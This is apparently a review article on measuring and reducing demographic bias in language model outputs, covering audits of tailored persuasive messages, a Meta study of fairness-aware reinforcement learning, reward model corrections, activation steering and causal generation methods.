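The index is cruder than these ratings. One message urged women in the Southwest to "lead the charge" but scored −1.70, partly because the index counts the "can" in "we can power progress" as a hedge. Another got the top score for agency, apparently because the software tagged "storms" in "We've seen storms worsen" as a verb. When a short message contains only one listed verb, changing that verb can move the score by 2.

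### The prompts and the five audits

In the later experiment, every message supports either climate action or vaccination. Each prompt specifies one of two genders, one of four age groups, one of five US regions and a theme, such as family health. The six climate themes give $2 \times 4 \times 5 \times 6 = 240$ prompts and the five vaccination themes give 200, for a total of 440 prompts with one message each. There are 220 counterfactual pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and 660 that differ only in age.

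Islam then ran five audits on the messages:

- Persuasive pressure: how far apart the two messages in a pair are on the Persuasion Bias Index.
- Formality: whether a classifier rates messages to one group as more formal.
- Emotional framing: how many of 28 labels, such as approval or caring, a classifier assigns significantly more strongly to one group's messages.
- Word associations: whether the typical nouns and adjectives for each group match stereotypes, such as career words for men and family words for women.
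- Fit: how well a message matches its intended audience and subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. This audit also compares the fit between groups.

Most of these audits give separate results for gender and age, so there are nine measures of disparity and one of overall fit. The aim is to reduce the disparities without letting fit fall too far:

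$$\min_{\theta} \; \big(F_1(\theta), \ldots, F_K(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta) \ge \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, each $F_k$ is a disparity, $P$ is the average fit and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable fit. No single training loss captures all these measures, so Islam applies the constraints to individual messages when choosing the training data.

The model being trained is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and its teacher is a version with 32 billion parameters. The teacher rewrites both messages in a pair together to make their tone, certainty and pressure comparable while keeping each relevant to its audience. Under the strictest rules, a rewrite must shrink the pair's gap in persuasive pressure by at least 0.05 and keep the fit score at 0.90 or more, without widening the gaps in formality, emotion or wording. The small model then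 trains on the messages that pass.

Other versions relax these rules, revise one message at a time, or have the small model revise its own messages. The preference versions also train the model to favor the best candidate over a weaker one. Reinforcement learning on matched prompts can directly reward the small model for treating a pair alike, but none of these versions does.

### Mixed results in both domains

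The tables show the untrained model and four of the nine trained versions. Lower is better in every column except fit. The "self-revised pairs" version had to reduce the gap in persuasive pressure but didn't have to pass the other tests.

Climate messages:

| Version | Pressure gap, gender | Pressure gap, age | Formality gap, gender | Emotions that differ by gender | Word gap, gender | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
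| Untrained | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.071 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.954 |
| Self-revised pairs | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.046 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.949 |
| Teacher, single messages | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.024 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.925 |
| Teacher, pairs, strictest rules | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.039 | 3 | 1.06 | 0.958 |
| Preference training | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.007 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.947 |

Vaccination messages:

| Version | Pressure gap, gender | Pressure gap, age | Formality gap, gender | Emotions that differ by gender | Word gap, gender | Fit |
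|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.959 |
| Self-revised pairs | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.046 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.963 |
| Teacher, single messages | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.913 |
| Teacher, pairs, strictest rules | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.007 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.962 |
| Preference training | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.950 |

For climate, self-revised pairs reduced all nine disparities and lowered fit by only 0.004. Having the teacher revise single messages narrowed the gender gap in pressure the most but gave the lowest fit. The strictest rules slightly improved fit but widened both pressure gaps, even though they were designed to select rewrites that narrowed those gaps.

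For vaccination, the strictest rules worked much better. They produced the smallest pressure gaps of any version and a higher fit than the untrained model, though the gaps in wording grew. Preference training, one of the best methods for climate, widened five of the nine disparities. It also did worse on all ten measures than the simplest version, in which the small model revised its own messages one at a time.

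Differences between age groups were more persistent. The untrained model's messages differed by age on 20 of the 28 emotion labels for climate and 24 for vaccination. After training, the counts ranged from 18 to 23 for climate and from 15 to 25 for vaccination.

Islam also tried the methods on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. Training on teacher-revised pairs that were only required to narrow the pressure gap reduced Gemma's gender gap on climate messages from 0.98 to 0.77, with almost no loss of fit. The same method made Gemma's vaccination messages worse on all ten measures. The preference-trained versions of Gemma had very little training data, with only 14 to 74 preference pairs per domain.

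### Does fairness have to cost fit?

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates, so a model on it can improve on one measure only by getting worse on another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) applies this definition to prediction errors and the gap in errors between groups.

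No method was best on every measure, and Islam describes them as occupying different regions of a frontier between fairness and personalization. But comparing ten versions only shows which of those ten are not outperformed by another on both fairness and personalization. Suppose one model has a disparity of 0.2 and a fit of 0.93, and another has 0.3 and 0.95. These results don't show that lowering disparity must reduce fit, because a third model with a disparity of 0.1 and a fit of 0.96 could still be possible, and it would beat both.

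The lack of an overall winner across ten measures is also unsurprising. If ten versions were ranked at random on ten independent measures, the chance that one of them came first on all ten would be $10 \times (1/10)^{10}$, or one in a billion. The real measures are related, so the true chance is higher, but it would still be remarkable for one version to come first on every measure.

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, report that fair-learning methods often produce models that fall short of the frontier, meaning the models could do better for some groups without doing worse for others. For yes-or-no classification, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error any classifier could achieve at each level of unfairness. A developer can use this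 estimate to see how much of a tradeoff comes from the data and how much from a poor method. Islam has no such estimate to compare the messages with.

The results give some reason to doubt that fairness and personalization must conflict here. In the vaccination domain, the three versions with the smallest gender gaps in pressure also had the three highest fit scores. Removing gender's influence made film recommendations less accurate, but a vaccine message may not have to give men more orders than women to suit them. It might have to if men respond better to orders, which this experiment didn't test.

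### One message per prompt, and no readers

Islam generated the messages with some randomness and kept one for each prompt, so a gap within a pair partly reflects chance. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such randomness can badly obscure a real effect when a medical AI agent makes yes-or-no decisions. If the agent prescribes an opioid to 50% of one group and 60% of another, its decisions for matched patients from the two groups will differ 50% of the time. But two runs for the same patient would differ 50% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second, an average of 49%. The ten-point disparity in prescribing therefore adds only one percentage point to the rate of differing decisions.

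The gaps in persuasive pressure seem to have the same problem. Judging from the test statistics in *Who Gets Which Message?*, GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.76. Two scores drawn from the same normal distribution with that spread would differ by 0.86 on average. Adding GPT-4o's actual difference of 0.23 between men and women would raise that average only to 0.88. This calculation overstates the noise somewhat, because the spread includes differences between themes and regions, which matched pairs hold fixed. Still, the untrained Qwen model's gender gaps were 0.83 and 0.84, so most of each gap may have little to do with gender.

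Even the improvements may be noise. Training reduced Qwen's gender gap in pressure by at most 0.09 for climate and 0.10 for vaccination. If the differences within pairs are roughly normal, chance alone would typically change the gap between two versions by about 0.08. Gemma's reduction of 0.20 is less likely to be noise, though it was the best of seven attempts. The clearest improvement is in emotional framing for climate, where 11 of 28 labels differed significantly by gender in the untrained model and between one and six did in the trained versions. One or two would be expected by chance.

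It would help to generate several messages per prompt and to check which group gets more pressure, not only how far apart the scores are. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also recommend using the same random seed for both members of a pair and reporting how much the output changes when the prompt stays the same. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

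The training data and the tests also used the same 440 prompts, so the results don't show whether the improvements would carry over to a new theme. Both trained models are small, and a stronger one might follow a simple instruction to keep its tone even. A high fit score may also be too easy to get. Every Qwen version averaged above 0.91, and a message can probably score well just by naming its audience, as one message does with "As a young adult in the Northeast".

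A message can score well on fit without persuading anyone. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested whether tailored appeals persuade people to donate. In two experiments, 1,300 people read appeals from six cancer charities and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. People and GPT-4.5 wrote versions tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, with two texts for each type of reader so that the results wouldn't depend on a single one. Tailored appeals did better than generic ones in only one experiment. In the other, appeals tailored to the wrong type of reader did worse.

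Other evidence is also mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which tailored messages added little to strong generic ones. It also distinguishes how persuasive people find a message from whether it changes their minds. If tailoring by age and gender has such small effects, a campaign could accept a slightly lower fit score to get a more even tone, and would probably lose few readers.

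## Training a chatbot to ignore identity only when it is irrelevant

A chatbot should explain mortgages the same way to a man and a woman, but it should name different people when asked for notable male or female filmmakers. Training that only rewards equal answers could teach a model to ignore gender in both cases. In a Meta study published in October 2026, Demir and colleagues tried to train a model to tell these cases apart. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning made their model treat groups less equally, so they changed the training to counteract this.

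### Which answers should match

The study uses 2,582 pairs of prompts. In 1,636 pairs the prompts differ in race (Black or White), and in 946 they differ in gender. Each pair has one of three labels.

| Label | Pairs | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Both people should get the same advice, with the same depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions for a Black or White user |
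| Dependent | 379 | The attribute changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | A tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if one version describes something impossible, if the answers must list different people, if the attribute changes a health risk or some other risk, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The labeler must cite the specific content that would differ. Answers to an invariant pair may still use different names and pronouns.

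The language model Kimi K2.5 built the pairs from prompts in four public datasets by swapping the race or gender of the person in them, or adding a race or gender where the prompt had none. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then checked and labeled the pairs, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. Another 725 prompts, such as "What is 5G?", mention no person.

Some of the labels are debatable. "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" is labeled invariant, but someone who mentions their race in a question about saving may want the answer to take it into account. Other prompts are unnatural, such as "How do I help white grandma find a Medicare plan?" The pairs also mix two kinds of fairness, since some change the user's identity and others change the identity of someone the user mentions. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels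 rest on contestable value judgments. They present the division into three classes, rather than the particular labels, as their contribution.

### How a reward model encourages tailoring

Demir and colleagues first tested Skywork, a public reward model, on answers that contained none of the race and gender words on their list. They scored each answer under both prompts in its pair, so only the prompt could make the scores differ. On average, the same answer scored 0.243 higher under the prompt about a White person than under the one about a Black person, and 0.236 higher under the prompt about a man than under the one about a woman.

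The difference also depended on which prompt the model had been answering. Answers to the White prompts scored 0.331 higher under the White prompt than under the Black prompt, while answers to the Black prompts scored only 0.153 higher. The average of these figures, 0.24, is a general preference for the White prompt. Half the difference between them, 0.09, is the bonus an answer gets for being scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this bonus was 0.15.

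*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar test, which adds "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical answers. Demir and colleagues report that this also changes reward models' preferences.

Whether these effects matter depends on how the training uses the scores. The study uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers, here 16, to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

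In this invented example, two answers are equally good, but one is in the style the model uses for White users and the other is in the style it uses for Black users. The scores include the general preference of 0.24 and the own-prompt bonus of 0.09.

| Answer | Score under White prompt | After GRPO | Score under Black prompt | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style for White users | 1.33 | +1 | 1.00 | −1 |
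| Style for Black users | 1.24 | −1 | 1.09 | +1 |

The general preference has no effect on training. Subtracting 0.24 from both scores under the White prompt would also lower their average by 0.24, so GRPO's normalized scores would stay at +1 and −1. But the own-prompt bonus changes which answer ranks higher, so GRPO trains the model to give White users one answer and Black users the other.

With only two answers, GRPO turns even a tiny difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. With 16 answers, differences in quality would usually matter more than the bonus. But the bonus pushes in the same direction throughout training, and it may be larger for answers that explicitly mention the group, which the test left out.

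### Four changes to the training

Demir and colleagues compared four ways to make the model treat the two prompts in an invariant pair alike. The simplest, Response Matching, penalizes the model when its next-token probabilities after the same partial answer differ between the two prompts. This penalty also discourages harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

The second, Reward Symmetrization, scores each answer under both prompts. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $r(x, y)$ the reward for answer $y$ under prompt $x$, and $\tau(y)$ the answer with its race or gender words swapped. An answer to $x$ gets the average

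$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\big]$$

In the example, both answers average 1.165, so the model no longer gains by matching its style to the user's race. But averaging doesn't penalize unequal scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

The third, Reward Expectation Matching, compares the average rewards of the answers to each prompt. Call these averages $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The aim is to minimize $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

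$$(\mu - \mu')\,\nabla_\theta \mu - (\mu - \mu')\,\nabla_\theta \mu'$$

The reward model doesn't change during training, so the parameters affect $\mu$ only through the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of each answer. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \mu = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

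The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes answer $y$ more likely. The gradient multiplies this factor by the gap between the two averages and by the reward for $y$. Training moves against the gradient to shrink the gap.

In practice, the averages have to come from the 16 sampled answers. If an answer counted toward the average used to estimate the gap, its own score would bias the estimate, so Demir and colleagues leave it out. They also measure each reward relative to the average of the other answers, which doesn't change the expected gradient. The reward for answer $i$ to prompt $x$ becomes

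$$z_i - \alpha\,(\bar{r}_{-i} - \bar{r}')\,(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i})$$

where $z_i$ is the ordinary GRPO reward, $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average score of the other answers to $x$, $\bar{r}'$ is the average score of the answers to $x'$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Answers to $x'$ get the matching correction with the opposite effect.

Suppose answers about men average 7 and answers about women average 5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An answer one point above its group's average would normally earn about 1. With the correction, it earns about 0.8 if it is about a man and 1.2 if it is about a woman. Better answers still earn more in both groups, so the correction does not reward the model for closing the gap by making answers about men worse. That would change only if the gap exceeded about 10 points.

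A more serious problem is that $\mu$ and $\mu'$ come from different prompts, whose scores need not be on the same scale. In the table above, if each user gets their own style, the average reward is 1.33 for the White prompt and 1.09 for the Black prompt. The gap of 0.24 comes entirely from the general preference, which GRPO alone would have ignored, and not from the tailoring. If the model gave both users the answer in the style for White users, the gap would grow to 0.33, even though it would now be treating them equally.

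The fourth method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, fixes this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $y'$ is an answer to $x'$. In the example, the gaps are now $1.33 - 1.24 = 0.09$ and $1.09 - 1.00 = 0.09$, which is exactly the effect of the tailoring. If both users got the same answer, both gaps would be zero.

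A program has to rewrite the answers first because a reward model would otherwise give "She can call her doctor tomorrow" a lower score under a prompt about a man just for its pronouns. The program swaps words from a fixed list and leaves phrases such as "White House" alone. It doesn't change names, but it does change words about other people, so "his son" becomes "her daughter". A tip to connect with "Black financial leaders" becomes a tip to connect with White ones, which would probably score badly under the White prompt. The method would therefore discourage the original tip, even if some Black users would find it useful.

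### What the changes achieved

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that never referred to a person, to minimize bias. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, once with ordinary GRPO and once with each of the four changes.

Three language models judged the answers to held-out prompts on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested remarks about identity. The study also used multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, including DiscrimEval, in which a model makes decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

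Ordinary GRPO made answers more helpful by the reward model's standards, but lowered the scores on all four criteria. The resulting model also had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on questions from the difference awareness benchmark where groups should be treated alike. When asked how to help a Black grandmother find a Medicare plan, the model recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and warned of disparities in care, but it did neither when the grandmother was White.

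All four changes reduced these problems while reaching similar rewards on prompts that mention no person, but each still failed in its own way:

- Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice tests but much less well on free text. It told a White user that race has "no statistical correlation with financial success", and told a Black user that Black households have fewer assets than the national median.
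- Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of commentary. One answer about mortgages gained a section called "Considerations for women". The researchers suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts.
- Reward Expectation Matching still changed the substance of some answers and framed some of them around identity or diversity.
- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the highest scores from the judges. Its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary disclaimers. On the Medicare question it scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 for ordinary GRPO.

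Every method left the model less even-handed than it was at the start. After Reward Expectation Matching, for example, the DiscrimEval gap was far larger than the starting model's. Even with the best method, the reward model scored answers written for a group 0.41 to 0.97 higher than rewritten answers from the other group. The own-prompt bonus at the start was 0.09 to 0.15, though that figure covers only answers with no race or gender words. Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the judges' scores.

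That is less serious than it sounds, because the starting model was also unhelpful. A model that rarely answered questions about people during training had little opportunity to learn to answer them differently.

The judges' scores warrant some caution. All three judges gave the same score in 81% of ratings on invariant pairs, but most scores were near the top of the scale, so they would often have agreed by chance. Weighted kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. It was only 0.26 for invariant pairs and 0.39 for dependent ones. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors, as Demir and colleagues point out, but not errors that all three judges share. The agreement figures also come from the starting model's answers, while the comparison between methods depends on the trained models' answers.

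Each judge also saw only one answer from a pair and had to imagine the other. Judges can easily catch explicit remarks about identity this way, but they will struggle to see subtle differences. When asked about Disneyland, one of the trained models recommended rides to a ten-year-old girl partly for their "gentle motion", while its list for a boy stressed action and adventure. Someone reading only the girl's list might not notice anything wrong.

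### Does the model still adapt when it should?

The earlier training used only pairs where identity was irrelevant (invariant pairs), so Demir and colleagues ran a second experiment that added pairs where identity matters (dependent pairs) and prompts that mention no person. They applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed method only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else. They conclude that mitigation improves invariance without suppressing adaptation, and suggest that "the model learns the boundary between the two classes".

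The judges' scores support the first part. On dependent pairs, ordinary GRPO's score fell during training, mainly because its answers became less judicious and less appropriate in tone. Both changed versions stayed close to the starting model's score and used the demographic information about as much as ordinary GRPO did. On agnostic pairs, they scored higher than ordinary GRPO under both the criteria for invariant pairs and those for dependent pairs.

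The multiple-choice results are less encouraging. On questions where the right answer differs between groups, ordinary GRPO and Reward Symmetrization became more accurate during training, while the transformed method stayed below both. On questions where groups should be treated alike, the transformed method kept its accuracy and the other two lost some. A model that had become more inclined to answer "no difference" would show the same pattern, without having learned to tell when identity is relevant. To show that the model had learned this, the method would have to improve accuracy on both kinds of question, or at least on one without lowering it on the other.

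There are two reasons for caution about the lower accuracy. Nearly half of the 1,819 questions concern affirmative action, where the benchmark's answers depend on its authors' values. Also, if the new objective lowered accuracy, a weaker version should lower it less, but accuracy on these questions was lowest at the smallest $\alpha$ tested, 0.05, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, the claim that adaptation is preserved holds for written answers, as judged by language models, but not for these questions.

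One of the earlier benefits also disappeared with the mixed training. The DiscrimEval gap grew to the same level under all three methods, so the mitigation made no final difference on yes-or-no decisions.

### Why OpenAI saw bias fall and Meta saw it rise

OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT seems to contradict Meta's, because Eloundou and colleagues found fewer harmful gender stereotypes after reinforcement learning. (The caption of their chart describes the axes in a way that would imply a rise, but the text is clear that bias fell.)

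OpenAI started with general chatbots that already produced measurable stereotypes, and its researchers chose mostly tasks where bias had appeared. Meta's starting models had been fine-tuned to minimize bias, so their bias could rise much more than it could fall.

The studies also measure different things. OpenAI's score covers only harmful stereotypes, while Demir and colleagues also marked answers down for irrelevant remarks about identity and for changes in tone. An answer that includes a section of mortgage advice for women might pass OpenAI's test but would lose points on Meta's. The same model could therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

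This seems to have happened within Meta's own experiment. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different groups, some of which give too little information to identify the right person. On those questions, every trained model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO, relied on stereotypes less than the starting model. So the two studies agree where their measures are most alike. Reinforcement learning seems to have made Meta's model less likely to use a stereotype when it lacked information, but more likely to tailor its answers when a prompt mentioned race or gender.

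The results may also depend on how each study signaled identity. OpenAI put a name in the user's profile, whereas Meta's prompts stated the race or gender. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of signal on hypothetical decisions, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model raised the average discrimination score from 0.007 to 0.018 when the prompts stated the attributes, but lowered it from 0.334 to 0.224 when the prompts only implied them. This fits the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's results, but the rise is tiny, and the score for age fell in both cases.

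OpenAI's reward signal could also have penalized stereotypes directly, and its final models may include other corrections. The most useful next step would be to apply OpenAI's stereotype score to Meta's model before and after training. Until someone does, neither study supports a general claim that reinforcement learning increases or reduces bias.

### Repairing the reward model instead

If the reward model is part of the problem, a developer could correct it before training the chatbot. Wang and colleagues did this using the independence penalties developed for text classifiers. The marginal penalty reduced discrimination on implied attributes to 0.107, about half the level with an ordinary reward model, and had little effect on general quality.

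This penalty applies to every prompt that mentions a group, whether or not the group is relevant, so a question about female filmmakers gets the same treatment as a cooking question that happens to mention a group. In principle, a developer could apply the penalty only to prompts labeled invariant, but the experiment didn't include such labels.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) divides attributes into sensitive ones, which should not influence the reward model, and an unrestricted one, which may. The developer of an educational chatbot might treat gender as sensitive and age as unrestricted, to keep explanations suited to a child's age while ruling out different advice for girls and boys. But the same division applies to every request, so gender can't be treated as irrelevant to a question about fractions and relevant to one about puberty.

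Their version of counterfactual fairness is also much weaker than the 2017 definition. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. The condition is that the average of $p$ be nearly the same for every sensitive group $S$ at each level $k$ of the unrestricted attribute $U$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[p \mid S = i, U = k] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S = j, U = k]\big| \le \mu$$

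Here $\mu$ is a small tolerance. The formula compares groups of real people without intervening on anyone's attribute. It requires the reward model to predict each group's preferences about equally well, but not to reward the same answers for each group. Suppose women in the data prefer warm answers and men prefer blunt ones. A reward model that predicts both preferences equally well satisfies the condition but would still teach a chatbot to be warm to women and blunt to men.

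Choi and colleagues prove that a chatbot trained with their reward model is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, up to a small error. How useful this guarantee is depends on the fairness measure. On BBQ, using their reward model to choose answers reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 10.6 with this fairness constraint, and to 6.8 with demographic parity. Accuracy on those questions fell by about a point or less. However, these results are compared with the original language model and not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fairness constraint.

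Other reward models are trained to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and trains the reward model to respond only to those qualities. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that predicts people's preferences and a part that should not. The first approach comes closer to being selective, because the list could include the user's sex for a medical question and omit it for a mortgage question. But both papers focus on problems such as rewarding answers for their length, so they don't show whether either approach would work for identity.

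### Changing activations while the model runs

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, without changing the reward model or the training. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* tests it on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables rather than text. The two datasets cover urinary infections in young children and whether criminal defendants in Florida will reoffend.

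Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran developed a method like the one Yan and colleagues used on film recommendations, but theirs finds the direction for race by comparing a person's record with a counterfactual version. They picked the layer where switching off the output reduced the effect of race the most. Even there the reduction was only 1.6%, so the model's use of race seems to be spread over many layers.

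They derived four directions, two from each dataset, and tested each on both datasets. The effect of race on predictions fell significantly in seven of the eight tests. A direction derived from records where only race had changed gave the largest reduction, lowering the average change in predicted probability by 15 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Directions from records that a language model had rewritten to be more realistic gave smaller reductions, between 2 and 9 points, but lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. In the eighth test, steering increased the effect of race by 17 points.

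One direction often works on both datasets, which helps if race should never matter but would be a drawback for a chatbot. A direction that suppresses race in every task would also suppress it when a user asks about Black filmmakers. A developer could steer only on requests where race is irrelevant, but would need a separate way to identify them, which is the hard part. The experiment used one strength for all records, so it didn't test selective steering. Steering also mainly reduced race's direct effect, while race's effect through other features stayed the same or grew slightly in several tests.

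### Choosing which causal paths to keep

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the user decide which influences of a protected attribute to remove. In the paper's example, an analyst needs fictional job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but accepts differences between the sexes that come from education. This is similar to business necessity in US discrimination law, which allows an employer to justify using a factor that affects groups differently.

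The system works in five steps:

1. A language model identifies the attributes in the request, such as sex, age, education and salary.
2. The system estimates how these attributes are related in real population data, such as the American Community Survey.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library, or has a language model propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and the system adjusts the estimated population accordingly.
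5. It draws a person from the adjusted population and instructs a language model to write a story with exactly those facts.

If the user removes every effect of sex, the system generates everyone as if they belonged to one reference group. For a person with sex $x$ and background $z$, such as age, the generated facts $y$ then satisfy

$$P_{\text{adjusted}}(y \mid x, z) = P_{\text{real}}(y \mid x_0, z)$$

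where $x_0$ is the reference group. The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$, so men and women of the same age get the same distribution of jobs and salaries.

The method worked well with four language models on three real datasets and one synthetic one. When the researchers removed all effects, the difference between groups was indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects through education, part of the salary gap remained, as intended. All four models gave similar results, which isn't surprising, because the facts come from the statistical model and the language model only puts them into words.

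This is the most selective of the methods, since the user can keep one causal path and remove another within the same request. But it doesn't learn which paths are acceptable, and it needs representative data and a credible causal diagram. These requirements are realistic for fictional job applicants, but much less so for the open-ended questions people ask a chatbot. For example, no survey contains the distribution of good answers to a question about saving money. The method also controls only the facts in a story, so the language model could still describe a woman's career in a warmer or less ambitious tone than a man's.
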